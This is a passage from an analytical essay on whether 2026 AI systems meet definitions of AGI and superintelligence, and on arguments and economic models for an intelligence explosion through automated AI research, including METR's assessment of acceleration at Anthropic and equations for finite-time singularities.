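A system could also be better than any person but worse than an institution. Such a system would meet Good's definition, and it could meet Bostrom's of 1998, because Bostrom doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. These groups do things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The system would not meet the much higher standard of Genewein and colleagues.

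A machine might outwit a large company in an afternoon and still lose to it over a decade, because institutions are strong but slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. Any cleverness the company adds, such as putting that employee there, took months or years of planning.

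The range of ability between a person and an institution is enormous, and "smarter than any person" is near the bottom of it. *Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the same reading group, describes the thresholds in Bostrom's model of machine growth. After the human level comes the point where a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and then what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. A machine that is smarter than any person might not stay at that level for long, since its owner could copy it and assemble an institution from the copies.

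### Theorems and coffee mugs

There are now systems that prove famous theorems but fail at simple visual questions. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, as well as AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids.

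Kelly and colleagues, a team from Google, study how the same models fail at things people find easy. They wrote questions that need no expertise and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The finished exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and 58 per cent of the questions include an image. The team then gave every question six times to each of 18 models, without letting the models use tools.

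On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right on all four tries at each question, which takes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92. Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and most were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

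Four people tried the original question in each family with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the questions in the final exam. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved.

Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test. If their errors were independent, someone with 90.8 per cent accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only 21 per cent of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because a person who can count mugs once can usually do it again. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70 per cent, well below its actual 92 per cent. It is fair to say that the best models are unreliable at easy visual questions, but not that people have been shown to do better.

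People and models fail on different kinds of questions. In the wider pool of 315 candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76 per cent, and most accurate on visual ones, at 84. On the final exam, the models scored highest on mathematics, at 98 per cent, and lowest on vision, at 83. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people confidently named a real treaty, a kind of mistake for which chatbots are often criticised.

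Some visual questions seem to be beyond a whole generation of models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of perception, eight models from different developers failed 461 of the 2,876 items on all three runs. Those results predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Paid work and judgement

Exam questions are short and have definite answers, unlike most paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In results that Anthropic released in November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. The top score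 had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the professional's work was still better on most of the projects.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65 per cent for the two leading models in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, the following month, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking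 out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

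METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person can do in 27 hours. The human times are those of a newcomer to a project, not of someone who knows it well. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a horizon three orders of magnitude below 27 hours would be about a minute and a half.

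The models did worse on METR's tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. They have no such check for the quality of a philosophical argument.

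### Which definitions the AI of 2026 meets

The easiest definition to meet is for AGI, not superintelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged that it "almost" met this definition but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He describes this uneven ability as "jagged."

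| Definition | What the machine must do | Public AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Mollick) | Match most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost |
| Weak superhumanity (Vinge) | Think like a human, but much faster | No; fast, but well below humans at some tasks |
| Ultraintelligence (Good) | Far surpass every person at every intellectual activity | No |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Far surpass the best people in practically every field | No |
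| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts | No |

These verdicts don't depend on whether counting coffee mugs is an intellectual activity. Planning a research project certainly is, and no model did that to Epoch's standard.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best argument on the other side, at least for quality superintelligence within mathematics, because people had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. But the proof alone can't show which of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence produced it. Human mathematicians might have found it with another century of effort, in which case speed or many parallel attempts would explain the success as well as a better kind of thinking would.

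### One scale or many

Critics object that all talk of surpassing humans assumes a single scale of intelligence, and that no such scale exists. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no good unit. A one-point gain on a benchmark can reflect a small step in ability or a huge one, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. This makes it hard to draw a growth curve for AI ability.

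Even two AI models can't always be ranked by overall intelligence, because each may be better at different tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but 164 for software, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities, but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. If there is no fact about which of two models is smarter overall, there may also be no fact about whether a model is smarter than a person.

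The objection holds for mixed cases. If a diplomat scores 9 at negotiation and 3 at algebra, and a machine scores 3 and 9, which one comes out ahead depends on how much weight each subject gets. But a machine that scored 10 at both would come out ahead under any weighting. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in "all the intellectual activities", so it needs no common scale for comparing algebra with negotiation.

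Bostrom's standard of "practically every field" is less secure because it allows exceptions. A machine that beats humans at 98 of 100 tasks loses overall only if the other two count for nearly everything, which they sometimes do. If a job requires all 100 tasks, the machine can't do it alone, but it may not have to, since a person can do the other two. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

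The number of tasks at which machines must outperform humans depends on what their superiority is supposed to bring about. To replace all human labour, they would need to master work as varied as plumbing and comforting people, but they need far less to speed up AI research. A model could be better than anyone at designing its successor and still miscount everyday objects.

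## The argument that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only two sentences of the 1965 paper. Written out as premises, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
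4. Each of those machines can design a better one in turn.
5. The result is an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The first step is a definition, and few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect. The claim that the process repeats is less certain. Good never states it, though Ord considers it implicit in the passage, and there is a fairly good case for it. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design something better than that machine. The new machine is a better designer than the first, so it can design a still better one for the same reason. This continues until no better machine is possible.

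But machines could go on building better machines forever without any of them becoming much better than the original. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the second is 5 per cent better than the first, the third is 2.5 per cent better than the second, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that built it, as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original. To show that there would be an explosion, the argument needs a further premise about how large the gains are and how long each one takes.

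### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine of human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
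2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only "absent defeaters", which covers wars, disasters and decisions not to build such machines. An intelligence explosion that took forty years would therefore fit the argument, and these qualifications make it much more cautious than the popular story.

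Chalmers gives two reasons to think there will be AI at all. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, and a computer could in principle emulate a brain. Such arguments were less necessary by late 2026, because the best models almost met Mollick's definition of AGI.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can develop further to get better results. Having children is a reliable way to create human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce a child ten times as clever. Training a model looks more extendible, because developers can add data and computing power. But models learn largely from what people have written, so they might stall near the level of the writers.

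*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that people may struggle to give superhuman systems useful demonstrations, but point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from trial and error instead. Much AI research and development (R&D) allows this, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Experiments in biology are slower and give noisier results. The step to AI+ is therefore most plausible for work that a machine can easily check itself, which includes much of what the loop needs.

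For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and after 25 generations the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. The argument excludes the series of shrinking gains only by assuming proportionate ones. Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the things that could make the argument fail.

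### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported such assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

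Diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent an explosion, however. In the same figures, chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly twenty times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice the density had meant twice the researchers, progress would have accelerated steeply even as ideas became harder to find. The comparison somewhat overstates this effect because Bloom's team, as Chan and colleagues point out, measured research by the money spent on it, and that money paid for laboratories as well as people.

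Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Such gains might mean that intelligence grows very slowly. But an extra point on a chess scale or a benchmark does not always add the same amount of usefulness for research. The feedback loop depends on how much research labour AI supplies, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that this labour rose by a large amount alongside a moderate recent rise in scores on the Epoch index.

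Proponents of the intelligence explosion do not dispute Thorstad's point that physical limits must eventually end the growth. They disagree with him about where those limits lie, and a limit thousands of times above human ability would come too late to prevent an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it is an extraordinary claim. That standard is reasonable for the full hypothesis, in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but less clearly so for acceleration alone. If AI did all the research with no outside input, progress could continue at a steady percentage rate only if the growing workforce exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. Otherwise progress would speed up or slow down, so a forecast of steady progress needs evidence too.

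Thorstad's strongest objection is probably about bottlenecks. Speeding up most of a process helps little if an essential part stays slow. In AI research, that part might be computing power, tasks that machines can't do, or waiting.

### Whether software alone could do it

Better chips need factories, which take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately. Most recent writers therefore ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress by improving only its software, with a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case that it could in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

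Suppose a company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can now run 2,000. Ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes the next one in nine months and the one after that in less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much, the next doubling takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows unless the company buys more chips or hires more people. If each takes exactly twice as much, every doubling takes a year and progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

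Economists express this balance as a number, the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in AI software that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38.

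Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates were right and stayed right after full automation. They assume that software currently takes 4.5 months to double in efficiency, and that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times faster than today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

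They also estimate how many researchers such a company could run. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models use roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a day, which works out to 20 million researchers. The team allows for a tenfold error either way and assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than a present one. That many researchers would also greatly hinder each other's work.

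Chan and colleagues themselves acknowledge good reasons to distrust the figures for r. The figures come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most current models, brings large gains at large scale but small ones at small scale. If hardware did contribute, r would be lower than the historical figure on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a crude measure that could mislead in either direction. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise r.

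In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Besides r, they had to choose values for the initial speed-up from automation, the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. No one has measured any of these three directly.

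### The compute objection

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of chips, a vast automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips will spend most of its time waiting to run experiments. But if clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, the workforce can keep progress going.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

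Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how far the firms shifted from people to chips in response. The elasticity was 2.58, which means that chips and thinking replace each other easily. They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with the biggest models, as they may, so that a lab needs enough near-full-size experiments rather than enough raw computing power. Such experiments have become more expensive, and on this assumption the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, millions of extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

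So the same data support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every firm and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". When they priced computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold for an explosion.

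The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. They already do this to some extent, and better methods might let them learn more this way. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data, most of which the companies hold, can settle the question.

### Tasks that resist automation, and waiting

If AI did 80 per cent of the work in a research project and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most five times faster, however fast the AI was. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to the large increase in code at Anthropic. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, free and instant code would only double their output.

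Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of the loop. AI can improve in efficiency, doing its present share of the research with less computing power, or in capability, doing a larger share. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. An explosion therefore requires machines that keep taking over new tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about human labour, and adds that a shortage of chips for training could slow the loop even if research went quickly.

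This bottleneck has been easing. According to figures from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But the remaining tasks may well be the hardest. For instance, the models' poor judgement about which experiments are worth running would matter more as they took over everything else.

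Some research steps also take time no matter how clever the researcher is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who pick hypotheses from a pool and test them one at a time. Intelligence is the chance of choosing the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and it doesn't affect how long a test takes. A researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to finish in a digital field, but 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long.

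The large difference mostly reflects Luuk's inputs. The simulation also leaves out one of the main benefits of intelligence, thinking of better hypotheses or quicker tests. But it does show why a leap in intelligence can't by itself bring the explosion within days that some versions of the story describe. AI research is mostly digital, but it has a slow test too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so training runs could become progressively shorter. Developers can also improve a model after its main training without starting again. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

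### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all of this evidence came from historical data and models. Then, from August to October, METR staff went to Anthropic to look for the acceleration directly, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in its assessment, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

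The public calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

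METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.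 METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that on trust. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A rival reading of the scores is that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then carried on at the old pace. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support this reading, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. That seems right as far as it goes, though two causes of a rising line are hard to tell apart after only a year.

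Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires increasing research labour by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from growing computing power as well as better software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster. Better software in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but the calculation rests on a simple formula and the staff's figure on their own impressions.

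### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

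Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was more hesitant in a private version, where it called a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the private report's main indicators to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

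In early November, Anthropic wrote in the securities filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Cotra, by contrast, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

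### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

A company that works at twice its former pace for four years makes eight years' worth of progress. If its pace instead doubles every year, to two, four, eight and then sixteen times the original, it makes thirty years' worth. The two cases are identical for the first year, and METR's measurements cover only about one year. A lasting doubling of pace would be very important, but progress would then continue at the higher speed without accelerating further.

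An explosion requires AI to keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached this point, though the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic's stock of chips was still growing while METR took its measurements. METR found that chips didn't cause the *acceleration*, but they may still have been essential to the progress. If Anthropic had stopped adding chips in October 2025, its pace might have doubled anyway, or it might have fallen.

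The figures that companies publish on their use of AI don't settle this either. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that this figure measures activity rather than productive research labour, and can't be used to work out r. In their mathematical model, progress explodes only if r is above 1, however busy the agents are. The time each round of improvement takes also limits how explosive the growth can become.

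Davidson, who helped make the original case for a software explosion, divides the loop into stages to see how far METR's report changes the odds. Better models now supply much more research labour than Davidson had expected. That labour has already sped up progress considerably without a matching acceleration in computing power, which contradicts economists who expected an immediate bottleneck. But Davidson still thinks a chip shortage could plausibly slow the loop later, and writes that things "still could go either way." Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

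## When growth reaches infinity in finite time

In some models of the self-improvement loop, the modeled quantity grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a date that can be calculated from the starting values. Most of these models are variations on one short equation, and the outcome depends mainly on a single number in it.

### The growth equation

The equation is dA/dt = kA^r. A stands for the ability of an AI system, or in many models its efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its growth. (This r is not the returns to research effort, which economists also call r, although both have their threshold at 1.)

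If r is 0, ability A has no influence on its own growth and rises in a straight line. If r is 1/2, A has to quadruple for its speed of growth to double, and A grows roughly as the square of time. For any r below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential in the long run. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date.

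Suppose r is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 0.25 per year. The easiest way to find when A becomes infinite is to follow 1/A. When A rises by a small amount, 1/A falls by that amount divided by A^2. A rises at a rate of 0.25 × A^2 per year, so the A^2 cancels and 1/A falls at a constant 0.25 per year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero at year 4, when A becomes infinite. Before then, A is 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3 and 8 at year 3.5. With the same starting value and k, A would have reached only 2 by year 4 if r were 0, and 2.72 if r were 1.

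### Computers that speed up computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a process that leads to the same curve. The cost of computing was halving about every four years through the work of a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. Solomonoff argued that once artificial researchers matched the human ones in number, the halving time would fall to two years.

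Ord retells the story with machines doing all the research. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers are programs, so they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on approaches 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. They come at years 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, as in the example above.

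Solomonoff's own version is more complicated because it includes spending on machines. The size of the research community, c, starts at 1 and follows dc/dt = 0.087(c^2 − 1) + R. R is the yearly spending, as a share of what it would cost at the start to buy machines equal to the whole human community. When c is large, the c^2 term dominates, so this is again the growth equation with an exponent of 2. If R is 1, c reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so a hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the wait less than fivefold.

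Solomonoff recognised that the weak point is the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and nobody could guarantee that another would arrive each time one was needed.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried several versions of the loop. In the first, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as independent inventions tend to do. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed again follows the growth equation with an exponent of 2. Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that each addition multiplies speed, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete.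 But weaker links between knowledge and speed still led to a singularity, except when speed was merely proportional to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. An exponent close to 1 only postpones the date. In the example with k at 0.25, an exponent of 1.1 moves infinity from year 4 to year 40, and 1.01 moves it to year 400, which is too distant to be of much practical interest.

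### How economists arrive at the exponent

Recent models take the exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general: dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each.

The exponent λ measures crowding. If it were 1, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. At 0.75, progress would be only about 32 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up research about thirtyfold.

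The other number, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever β is above zero. A human workforce that never grows therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology grew exponentially because the population did.

If AI does the research, better software also adds researchers, so L becomes computing power, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency, A. This brings in another factor of A^λ, and the exponent in the growth equation becomes r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is larger than β.

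If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.25. When A doubles, the workforce also doubles, which raises the growth rate by 68 per cent after allowing for crowding. Ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the rate by 29 per cent. The net gain is 19 per cent, so each doubling takes about 84 per cent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If β were 1, r would be 0.75 and growth would be slower than exponential.

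A fixed stock of chips for experiments can also prevent a singularity. In one case that Whitfill and Wu consider, research needs both labour and chips, so only part of λ counts. If labour and chips had equal weight, the exponent in the example would fall from 1.25 to 0.875, and there would be no singularity.

The returns to research effort, λ divided by β, pass 1 at the same point as this exponent. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use for AI research, the exponent is about 1.39. Li and colleagues calculate that the same equation reaches infinity in month 19, about two months after the ninth doubling, so infinitely many more doublings have to fit into that gap. Chan and colleagues regard this as a breakdown of the model, since researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited.

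### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In an equation with a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Tadepalli, for example, could define an intelligence explosion as either sustained acceleration or infinite technology in finite time, because both occur under the same conditions in that model. In an August 2026 paper, Ord showed that this equivalence results from the choice of equation, and that a feedback loop can keep accelerating forever without a singularity.

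Ord replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, f(A). For A to outgrow every exponential, its percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to pass any fixed level eventually. For a singularity, the times A spends at each level, which are proportional to 1/f(A), must also add up to a finite total over all levels up to infinity.

The function A log A meets the first condition but not the second. A's growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit but very slowly, so the time A needs to square itself never changes. If A takes eight months to go from 10 to 100, it takes another eight to reach 10,000 and eight more to reach 100 million. Each step doubles the logarithm of A. This double-exponential growth is extremely fast, but A is finite on every date. If f(A) is A(log A)^2 instead, A does reach infinity in finite time.

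Moravec had found the same kind of growth in 2003, and Kurzweil preferred it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, acknowledges that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity. But Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and thinks the historical data fit a double exponential. He bases his theoretical argument on the value of networks. If the Internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value of a network of size n is then proportional to n log n, and he uses a term of this form for the growth of knowledge.

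Kurzweil also derives the double exponential a second way, by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially on its own. Sandberg objects that greater knowledge should speed up economic growth and so increase that spending. He says any such feedback would bring back the singularity. That is slightly too strong, because spending that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would give A log A again. But spending proportional to any power of knowledge, even a small one, would bring it back, so Kurzweil's curve stays finite only under a rather delicate assumption.

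Ord can imagine A log A arising in AI research, for instance if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Even a little crowding or difficulty in finding ideas could prevent this. Ord would have treated the case as a footnote if the loop took no time.

### The time around the loop

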